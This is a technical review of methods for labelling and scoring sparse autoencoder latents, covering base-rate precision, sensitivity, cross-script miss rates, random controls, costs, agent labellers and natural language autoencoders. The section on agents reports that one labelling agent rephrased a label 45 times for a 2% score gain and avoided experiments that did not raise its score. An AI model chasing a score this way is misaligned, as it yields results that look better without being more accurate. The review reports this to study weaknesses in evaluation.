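In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare each latent's encoder direction with the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model, to see which tokens should activate the latent. They also compare its decoder direction with the output matrix, as in VocabProj, to see which tokens the latent promotes. They use neither sample text nor an explainer.

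Liu and Deng then check whether the ten highest-ranked tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and whether the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model promote a coherent group of tokens. These percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so they don't measure how many latents have a meaning. The spelling test also favours variants of one word, so a latent that promotes the names of different cities could easily fail it.

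In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many latents match a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none promote a coherent group of output tokens. In the last layer, more than half promote such a group. This helps explain why output labels work badly for early layers.

Liu and Deng also look for latents that influence attention, an effect that a list of promoted tokens would not reveal. At each token, the model computes a *query*, which determines which earlier tokens it draws information from, and a *key*, which determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the next layer's query and key matrices shows how the latent should change the query and key.

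Switching off latents with a strong predicted effect on attention changed it far more than switching off comparison latents active on the same token. The typical change was at least 43 times as large for latents that affect queries and at least nine times as large for those that affect keys. An ordinary label could accurately describe the text that activates such a latent and still omit its main function. The weights reveal that function without any example text, but a person or an explainer still has to put it into words.

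## How labels are scored and what the scores miss

Researchers usually test labels with another language model, the *scorer*, on text that the explainer did not receive. Paulo and colleagues compared five new scoring methods with the older one that Bills and colleagues used for neurons. Their prompts for several of the methods use the example label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position".

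### Six ways to score one label

| Score | What the scorer receives | What it must do | Good outcome for the tight-end label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and an excerpt | Predict the latent's strength on every token | High values on "tight end", near zero elsewhere |
| Detection | The label and five unmarked excerpts | Decide which excerpts activate the latent | Yes for a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski, no for one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings* |
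| Fuzzing | The label and five excerpts with some tokens marked | Decide whether the marked tokens activate the latent | Yes if the marks are on "tight end", no if they are on "about" in a sentence about football coaches |
| Surprisal | The label and an excerpt | Give the probability of the excerpt's words | The label makes the Gronkowski sentence more probable |
| Embedding | The label and an excerpt | Turn each into a vector | The label's vector is close to that of the Gronkowski sentence |
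| Intervention | Text that the model writes while a researcher amplifies the latent | Give the probability of the label | The label becomes more probable because the text mentions football positions |

The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so guessing gives about 0. Detection and fuzzing scores are the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. Detection is less strict than fuzzing because the scorer only has to recognise the right kind of passage, not the right token.

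For surprisal, a language model computes the probability of each excerpt twice, once after the label and once after the generic label "Various unrelated sentences":

$$\log p(\text{excerpt}\mid\text{label})-\log p(\text{excerpt}\mid\text{generic label}).$$

This difference should be larger for excerpts that activate the latent. The final score is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen activating excerpt gets a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Embedding scores are also AUROCs, calculated from the similarity between the label's vector and each excerpt's vector.

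Intervention scoring is the only one of the six that tests a latent's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues had the model continue 30 prompts by up to eight tokens, with and without amplifying the latent. The score is the average of

$$\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{amplified text})-\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{ordinary text}).$$

Comparisons between latents require the same strength of amplification, measured by how much it changes the model's next-token probabilities. Strong enough amplification can make a model repeat the same words whatever the prompt, which is trivially easy to describe.

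Every scoring method needs a precise label. In one example from the detection prompt, the correct answer for the tight-end label is no for a sentence about a defensive end but yes for one about a tackle and a guard. Defensive end, tackle and guard are all football positions, and the label gives no basis for treating them differently.

### How well the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels from their Gemma 2 9B dictionary with five of the methods. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means that two methods put the labels in the same order:

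| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation test whether a label identifies the right tokens, while detection, embedding and surprisal test whether it identifies the right passages. Fuzzing agreed most closely with human ratings of 81 labels, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and just over 0.3 for embedding and surprisal.

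Differences between a label's scores can show what is wrong with it. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It describes the active tokens well, but such verbs are so common that it doesn't help the scorer find the right passages. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily distinguish a marked address from other marked text, but it couldn't predict which parts of the address activate the latent.

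Fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation in the layer that Paulo and colleagues examined most closely, so a latent with a low fuzzing score isn't necessarily meaningless. It may have an effect that is easy to describe, as the reputation latent does.

Scores also depend on which model does the scoring. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 70B with the 8B version as scorer, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Readers therefore can't directly compare scores from projects that use different scorers.

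### The base-rate problem

Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, but activating excerpts usually make up a far larger share of scoring tests. Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing labels by scoring the labels on 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per latent. On a balanced test like this, a label that matches 90% of the activating excerpts and wrongly matches 5% of the others has an accuracy of 92.5%.

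Suppose the latent is active in one of 10,000 passages, and someone applies the label to a million passages of ordinary text. The latent is active in 100 of them, and the label catches 90. It also flags 5% of the remaining 999,900, which makes 49,995 false alarms. The share of flagged passages that really activate the latent is then

$$\frac{90}{90+49{,}995}\approx0.2\%.$$

This share is called the *precision*. If $p$ is the share of passages that activate the latent, $r$ the share of those that the label catches, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

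$$\text{precision}=\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}.$$

With $r$ fixed at 90%, the precision is:

| False-alarm rate | Latent active in 1 of 1,000 passages | 1 of 10,000 | 1 of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 8% | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 47% | 0.9% |

False alarms become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow, because larger dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts. The usual tests are also much too small to measure the false-alarm rates that matter. Even if a scorer makes no mistakes on 100 random non-activating passages, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. For a latent active in one of 10,000 passages, that would mean a precision of only 0.3%. AUROC has the same weakness, since it compares activating and non-activating excerpts but ignores how common each kind is.

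When the latent is active, its label fits the text 90% of the time, but the latent is inactive on almost all text that fits the label. The label is therefore useful for interpreting the latent when it is active, but not for predicting which text will activate it.

Low precision often means that a label is too broad. For example, "the word stop" is too broad for EleutherAI's latent that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose one passage in 1,000 contains "stop", and a tenth of those have it after one of these two words. The label then fits every passage that activates the latent, but 90% of the passages it fits don't activate it. A random sample of 100 non-activating passages has a 91% chance of not containing "stop", so this poor label would usually get a perfect score.

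Harder counterexamples make such mistakes easier to find. EleutherAI tried using text that activates other latents with similar directions, and Paulo and colleagues note that many labels can't distinguish a latent from these neighbours. A score on hard counterexamples doesn't measure a label's precision in ordinary text, because researchers choose them to be difficult. To measure that precision directly, a researcher would have to apply the label to a large random sample of passages and check whether the latent is active in the ones it flags. The sample has to be large because a latent active in one of every 10,000 passages would be active in only about 100 out of a million.

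### Latents that miss text they should catch

A mismatch between a label and its latent can have causes other than a bad label. EleutherAI had a language model write ten texts from each of 300 labels for a GPT-2 dictionary, and for a significant fraction of the labels, the texts did not activate the corresponding latents. The labels may have left out necessary context, the model may have written poor examples, or the latents may respond to only some of the text about their concept.

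In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolate this last possibility by leaving the label out of the test. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activate a latent and asked it to write ten similar texts. A latent's *sensitivity* is the share of these new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding a label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise.

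Most latents did well, but a good label score didn't guarantee high sensitivity. In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, people compared 62 of the failed ones with the original excerpts, without knowing which texts were real. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts, and only one failure seemed unrelated. The latents therefore did not activate on some text that a person would group with their other examples.

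Ordinary scoring rarely detects when a latent fails to activate on text that fits its label. Its positive examples all come from text that already activates the latent, and its random negative examples seldom contain the concept. Feature absorption is one known cause of such failures. A latent for words starting with S can have an excellent label score even if it never activates on "short", because "short" is unlikely to appear among a few dozen random excerpts.

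Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. For Gemma 2 2B, it averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found a similar decline in seven types of autoencoder, including Matryoshka dictionaries, even though these reduce absorption. Allowing more latents to be active raised sensitivity.

These averages cover only part of each dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, as well as those that often stopped activating when the excerpt was shortened. This removed about half of the latents in the smaller dictionaries and 79% of those in the million-latent dictionaries. The sensitivity of rare latents and of those that depend on long context is therefore unknown.

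### Labels in other languages and scripts

The test text is usually similar to the text that produced the label, so a good score may not carry over to other kinds of text. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting between them changes the letters but not the language, wording or meaning.

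The experiment used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with a reworded version of each. Native speakers checked the rewordings. Karne ran the sentences through Google's Gemma 3 27B and recorded which latents in the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries were active on the last token. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation shared on average 39% of the latents active on either, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Many latents therefore respond to meaning across languages.

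Karne then selected latents that were active on both the English original and the reworded Russian version, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content instead of spelling or grammar. If such a label is accurate, the latent should be active on every version of the sentence. The *miss rate* is the share of cases in which it was not:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
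|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was about four times the rate for reworded English. One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. Forms that are probably rarer in the training text had higher miss rates. English accounts for over 40% of web pages, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and Serbian websites use the Latin alphabet more often than Cyrillic.

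The gap between English and Serbian arises partly because Karne chose latents that were already active on English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem, since Karne used neither to choose the latents. At layer 53, latents missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, and this difference can't come from the meaning.

It is less clear that the labels are to blame. Miss rates were almost the same when Karne included latents whose labels did not describe content, so the results mainly show how the latents behave. The dictionaries also averaged only 10 to 20 active latents, and a more general latent may have been active instead of a specific one. Either way, someone relying on a single latent labelled "deception" could miss deception in a less common language or script, and could not tell this from the label.

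### Comparing whole dictionaries

Researchers also average label scores over a sample of latents to judge a whole dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench's version of this score, which resembles detection scoring. Five runs on the same Gemma dictionary gave a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. If two dictionaries were each scored once, their scores would have to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful.

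The label score is repeatable, but it couldn't reliably distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary from three random seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures, not including the label score, reliably separated the variants. Chanin also couldn't check whether the score rises with a dictionary's true quality, because that requires artificial data with known features, and those features have no meaning that a label could describe.

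### Random controls

Another check is to make part of the system random and see whether label scores fall. The results depend on which part is random:

| Random part | Result | Normal result |
|---|---|---|
| The label | Median fuzzing score of 0.51 | 0.76 |
| The whole dictionary | Median fuzzing score of 0.55 | 0.76 |
| The decoder, which training can change only partly | Mean label score of 0.88 | 0.90 |
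| The encoder | About 30% of latents score above 0.7 | Mean of 0.90 |
| The language model's weights | Fuzzing scores similar to the normal ones | |
| The token embeddings, with new noise at every occurrence | Fuzzing scores near chance | |

The first two results, from Paulo and colleagues, show that the scores measure something, because they can be used to reject a wrong label and a completely untrained dictionary.

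The next two come from Korznikov and colleagues, who trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at or near their random starting values. They labelled 200 latents per dictionary and tested each label on 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. In the version that scored 0.88, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of coming close to a given feature of the model, and conclude that a high label score doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's features.

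That conclusion is right, but this particular control is weaker than it looks. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random vector $\mathbf{r}$ can still be

$$0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{f},$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is any perpendicular direction that training chooses, including almost all of a real feature. More importantly, label scores depend on when a latent activates. The encoder determines this, and in this version the encoder was free to learn. The fairer control for labels is the one with a random encoder, which did much worse, although 30% of latents above 0.7 is still a surprisingly large share.

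Trained dictionaries also did better than partly random ones on other measures. They explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at predicting a concept from one latent in 21 of 30, and at editing the model's answers in 20 of 30. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

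The last two rows come from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). Heap and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained models. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference for a one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models.

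A network that has learned nothing can have accurate labels because it still receives meaningful text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of features, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $\mathbf{z}$ their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The features change direction but keep their strengths, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues think this explanation is plausible, and show in small experiments that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser. Giving the same word a different random vector each time it appeared removed this structure, and the scores fell to near chance.

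The strongest activations of one latent from a random network were all on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. A label such as "the word trainers" would be accurate and would deserve a high score, but the latent only identifies a word in the input, so the score wouldn't show that the network has learned to represent anything.

Trained models do have more abstract latents, and Heap and colleagues could detect them by measuring the variety of tokens that activate each latent. This variety increased from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, where latents that responded to many different tokens tended to have poor labels. Only the trained models had a notable group of latents with both high variety and high label scores. Average label scores hide this difference because a latent for one word counts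 as much as a latent for an abstract idea.

### What a high score supports

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label at three levels. A label that rests only on selected activating examples has weak support. If it also predicts activations on new positive and negative examples, the support is moderate. Stronger support requires difficult counterexamples and tests that distinguish the latent from similar ones. By this standard, a high detection score with random negative examples is moderate evidence.

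If the tight-end label scored 0.9 on such a test, it would separate most passages that activate the latent from randomly chosen ones, in text like the test sample. The score wouldn't show that the latent is active whenever a text mentions a tight end. Showing that would require a sensitivity test in every language of interest. The score also wouldn't show that the model uses the latent's direction when it writes about football. To test that, researchers have to change the latent's strength and observe how the output changes.

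## Stronger labellers and the cost of labelling everything

A one-shot label, where the explainer reads some examples and answers once, costs a small fraction of a cent. Labellers that compare many candidates or run experiments cost hundreds or thousands of times as much, and the evidence that their labels are better is mixed.

### The price of a label

Paulo and colleagues put the price of one-shot labels from Llama 3.1 70B at \$200 per million latents, or \$0.0002 each. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, paid about \$0.046 per neuron for a more thorough method, which they used on all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne used an *agent*, a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools, to run experiments on each latent. This cost between \$0.39 and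 \$1.70 per latent.

| Method | Per latent | 34 million latents | 1 billion latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot label | \$0.0002 | \$6,800 | \$200,000 |
| Many candidates, tuned models | \$0.046 | \$1.6 million | \$46 million |
| Agent that runs experiments | \$0.39–1.70 | \$13–58 million | \$0.4–1.7 billion |

These totals are for one dictionary at one layer, and they include dead latents, which don't need labels. Only about 12 million latents in the 34M Claude dictionary are alive, so labelling them with the agent would cost \$5–20 million.

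The one-shot price is probably too low. Paulo and colleagues' own scoring costs come to about \$0.35 per million tokens. At that rate, the 1,280 tokens of example text alone would cost \$0.0004 per latent. In its 2024 blog post, EleutherAI priced a million labels at \$160 with GPT-4o mini and \$3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A billion labels at the Claude price would cost \$3.4 million, far less than using the agent. EleutherAI also estimated that its pipeline could process 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for \$1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about \$200,000 for earlier methods.

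Choi and colleagues paid more mainly because they generated many candidate descriptions. Neurons in this model can have strongly positive or strongly negative values, so each neuron needed two descriptions. For each description, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini wrote 25 candidates, and a small model trained to simulate activations picked the best. The 50 candidates per neuron cost less than a tenth of a cent each, including scoring. A latent's strength is never negative, so the same method should cost about half as much per latent.

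Adding more candidates soon helped less, but after the explainer was trained on the winning descriptions, 50 of its candidates were as good as about 150 would have been from the original explainer. On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged a simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. At that speed, labelling 34 million latents would take about 2 million hours, or a year's work for a thousand people.

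### Testing costs more than labelling

Paulo and colleagues also priced the scoring methods, assuming 100 excerpts per latent and, except for the embedding test, Llama 70B as the scorer:

| Test | Per 100,000 latents | 34 million latents | 1 billion latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | \$50 | \$17,000 | \$500,000 |
| Detection | \$588 | \$200,000 | \$5.9 million |
| Fuzzing | \$676 | \$230,000 | \$6.8 million |
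| Simulation, cheapest version | \$3,600 | \$1.2 million | \$36 million |

Detection and fuzzing together cost about 60 times as much as the one-shot label they test. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer multiplies that cost by about nine. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest using the embedding test to find the bad labels, so that researchers can concentrate on improving them.

Measuring a label's precision in ordinary text takes many more excerpts. At the same price per excerpt, a detection test on a million random passages would cost about \$59 per latent, or \$2 billion for 34 million latents. Researchers can afford this test for a sample of latents but hardly for a whole dictionary.

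### An agent, a one-shot labeller and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne began by checking one-shot labels by hand. They used EleutherAI's Delphi software, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer, to label the first 50 latents of a 16,000-latent dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A good label had to cover most of the latent's activations, account for edge cases and have clear limits. It also had to mention any clear effect on the output and fit into one or two short sentences. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed:

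- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input text when the latent seemed easier to describe by its effect on the output.
- Two were wrong. One latent responds to tokens ending in "u", but its label was about short substrings.
- Three were unclear or too long. One used 89 words for a latent that responds to dates and times in formal event announcements.

They then built an agent to avoid these failures. It forms a hypothesis about a latent from examples across the whole range of activation strengths and from the tokens that the latent promotes. It then tests the hypothesis by writing texts that should activate the latent and texts that should not, including pairs that differ in a single element and texts meant to disprove the hypothesis. For one latent, sentences about music videos helped show that it responds to recorded evidence and not to every use of the word "video".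 The agent can also amplify a latent, and score and revise its own label.

Human experts labelled the same latents using Neuronpedia, where they could test prompts and amplify latents. The table gives the average scores for the 27 latents that all three methods labelled:

| Labeller | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Latents with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
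| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens per latent and scored slightly lower than the one-shot labeller. The experts did much worse than either, even though they wrote their labels to meet the criteria for a good label.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that simple, often broad labels score higher even when a more detailed label is more accurate. One latent had the one-shot label "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also included "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any text that fits the first label also fits the second, and the two added phrases are rare in random text. The two labels should therefore have scored nearly the same, so the gap probably came from errors by the scorer. On the embedding test, which doesn't use a language model to apply the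 label, the human labels scored within two percentage points of the others.

The scores also influenced the agent. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. On one latent, it rephrased the label 45 times to gain 2%, without investigating further. It rarely amplified latents because the results didn't improve its scores, even though about 15% of the latents were best described by their output.

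The other possible explanation is that many latents have no short, accurate description. Weaker activations make up over 98% of the total and are much noisier than the strongest ones, so an accurate label needs many qualifications. Parkhamchuk and Payne measured how much of each latent's activation came from its most common token. For latents where that share was at least half, the one-shot labels averaged 89.5% and the agent's labels 91.6%. For latents where it was below a tenth, the averages fell to 76.2% and 74.2%. Each group had only five latents.

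Both explanations may be partly right, but the second doesn't explain why the experts did so much worse than the automated methods on the same latents. The automated methods hadn't reached a firm limit either, because a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label outscored both. The study covers 27 latents from one dictionary for one small model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automated labels and scored all of them. A stronger scorer might handle detailed labels better. The gap was much smaller in the neuron study by Choi and colleagues, where the human expert could see the scores and revise.

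### Agents judged by the text they can predict

Agents do better when the test resembles their own experiments. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which GPT-5 plays several roles. The system proposes several explanations of a latent from ten strongly activating excerpts, writes a test text for each explanation, and measures the latent's activation on that text. It then accepts, rejects or refines each explanation, or tries another test. The final label can include more than one surviving explanation.

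Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's one-shot method, also using GPT-5. Their main measure was *generative accuracy*. A language model writes new sentences from the label, and the score is the share of sentences that activate the latent to at least half its highest recorded strength. Across four layers in each of three models, the agent improved this score by 29% to 458%. The largest gain was from 0.12 to 0.67, and the percentage is high because the starting score was very low. The average over all 12 layers rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while the average simulation score rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

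One latent shows where the improvement comes from. Its one-shot label described English contractions with "n't", but the latent did not activate on "won't" or "don't", so the agent narrowed the label to "can't". Ordinary scoring would rarely reveal such a mistake. Han and colleagues tested only ten latents per layer, and each round of the process used about 26,500 tokens.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) ran a larger comparison. Their agent revised a one-shot label up to four times and ranked all the versions on seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 64% of 1,600 latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

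These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each original label competes with up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would still rank first 80% of the time by chance. Some revisions were clear improvements, though. One original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but did not mention that the latent responds to informal French. When several unrelated explanations fit a latent equally well, the agent reports this instead of choosing one.

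### Explainers that read a latent's direction

An explainer can also work from the latent's direction, without any example text. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, start with the instruction-following version of the model that the dictionary describes, so the direction has the right number of dimensions. The prompt asks for an explanation of a feature and contains a placeholder token. After the model's second layer, they add the latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the placeholder's activation $\mathbf{h}$, scaled to the same length:

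$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\frac{\|\mathbf{h}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|}\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

The later layers then process the direction as if it were part of the text, and the model writes a label.

A model needs training to do this well. He and colleagues first trained their model to reproduce existing Neuronpedia labels for 10,000 to 40,000 latents. The model then wrote six candidate labels for each of several thousand more latents, and another language model wrote four texts from each candidate. The candidate whose texts activated the latent most strongly became the preferred answer, and a plausible but weaker one became the rejected answer. He and colleagues trained the model on these pairs, which made labels like the preferred ones more likely, and repeated the process once with new candidates.

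They tested 300 new latents per layer. In a separate test, three people used each label to decide which of two similar texts activates a latent, for 50 latents each:

| Labeller | Generative accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Generative accuracy, Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | Correct human choices out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o mini) | 33.9% | 37.6% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 35.3% | 37.3 |
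| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 44.4% | 40.7 |
| Trained explainer | 58.4% | 53.6% | 43.7 |

In all six layers tested, the trained explainer beat the best alternative on generative accuracy by about 3 to 9 percentage points. That measure is close to what the training rewards, so the human test, in which guessing would give 25 correct choices out of 50, is stronger evidence.

The trained explainer also gave similar labels to unrelated latents less often. Of the 10% of latent pairs with the least similar directions, 3.7% were in the top 10% for label similarity, compared with 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels. If label similarity were unrelated to direction similarity, the figure would be about 10%.

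However, the reward depends on the strongest activation a label can produce, so it favours descriptions of what activates a latent most strongly. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but the labels became worse at describing the latent's effect on the output.

For models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the whole procedure takes roughly ten hours on a single A100 processor. At the rate Choi and colleagues paid for processors, this costs less than \$20, plus the cost of the language model that writes the test texts.

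*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method without the activation feedback. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 27B on 48,000 latents whose existing labels matched their examples well. On new latents selected in the same way, another model judged that Gemma's label agreed with the existing one 52–56% of the time. Agreement reached 80.5% for latents at the start of the dictionary, which Matryoshka training tends to make more general. Before training, agreement was below 3%.

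The trained model also worked on a different dictionary for the same layer, agreeing with existing labels 57–66% of the time without further training. Otherwise, examples would have to be collected again for each new dictionary. Smaller models did much worse, with the 1-billion-parameter version agreeing at most 20% of the time outside the more general latents. Agreement is an imperfect measure, because the judge accepted labels that were broader or narrower than the original, and the original could be wrong.

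### Can labelling keep pace with larger dictionaries?

Researchers who can afford to train a dictionary can also afford to label it once, because the cost of labelling grows in proportion to the number of latents, while training compute grows faster. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would multiply the labelling cost by 83 and the training compute by between 1,500 and 7,000.

Agents are too expensive to use on every latent, but researchers could reserve them for the difficult ones. *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* (2026) proposes sorting latents by how similar the tokens are around their strongest activations. Cheap methods would label latents with an obvious pattern in the input or output, a frontier model would handle less obvious patterns, and people would examine the rest. Nobody has tested this scheme. If 5% of 34 million latents needed an agent,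 the cost of using agents would fall to between \$0.7 million and \$2.9 million.

Rare latents are a harder problem because most labelling methods need examples. Finding 40 examples of a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require searching about 40 billion tokens. For a billion-latent dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's dot products alone would take about 730,000 A100-hours at 40% of peak speed. That would cost about \$1.3 million at the rate Choi and colleagues paid, more than six times the price of the one-shot labels. Saving examples during the last part of training would avoid much of this cost, because training already computes the same dot products.

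Explainers that read directions don't need this search, and a researcher could test the labels they produce by writing new text and checking whether it activates the latent. But Meng and colleagues trained and tested only on latents with coherent examples and good existing labels, so their results don't show how well the method works on latents with almost no examples.

Label quality is a more serious limit than price. Meng and colleagues manually examined 200 random latents from a dictionary of 262,000 for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them (77.5%), the strongest examples showed no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the remaining 45, the Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. Only 11.5% of the latents had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. This is far below the 62% of labels that passed Parkhamchuk and Payne's check, but they used a much smaller dictionary,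 a different model and different criteria.

The experiment in *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* gives a similar impression of another layer of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 40 latents using the five strongest examples of each, and another Claude model tested the labels on the next ten. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. One label was about the online marketplace Redbubble, which appears in the latent's top three examples, but the eighth example is about an Indian bandit. A better explainer can correct an inaccurate label, but it can't briefly describe a latent whose activations have nothing in common.

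Labelling combinations of latents would cost far more than labelling single latents, because doubling the number of latents quadruples the number of pairs. One-shot labels for all 72 trillion pairs of the 12 million alive Claude latents would cost about \$14 billion, and labels for all pairs of a billion latents would cost \$100 trillion. Even labelling only the pairs that occur together would be too expensive, since a single token with 300 active latents has about 45,000 pairs, which would cost \$9 to label.

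Researchers would therefore have to label combinations only when they need them. Meng and colleagues tried this by adding two directions to the explainer's activations at once. The explainer produced "river overflow" from a latent for river names and one for overflowing, and "love of coffee" from latents for love and coffee. These are selected examples, and the meaning of each pair is easy to guess from its parts. A harder test would be whether the explainer can name New York City from the two broader latents that together identify it.

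## Describing activations in words without a dictionary

A dictionary describes an activation one latent at a time, which is why combinations of latents need their own labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that describes the whole activation at once in ordinary English. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a short text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

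### From activation to text and back

Both models start as copies of the target model, the one whose activations the researchers want to read. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The researchers run text through the target model, record a token's activation at one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length one. Call the result $\mathbf{x}$.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which $\mathbf{x}$ takes the place of one token, much as in the trained explainers for latents. It writes four or five short passages about the vector.
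3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads this description. A learned linear map turns its activation on the last token into the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
4. Both models learn from the squared error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer affects the error only through the words it picks, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest errors more likely.

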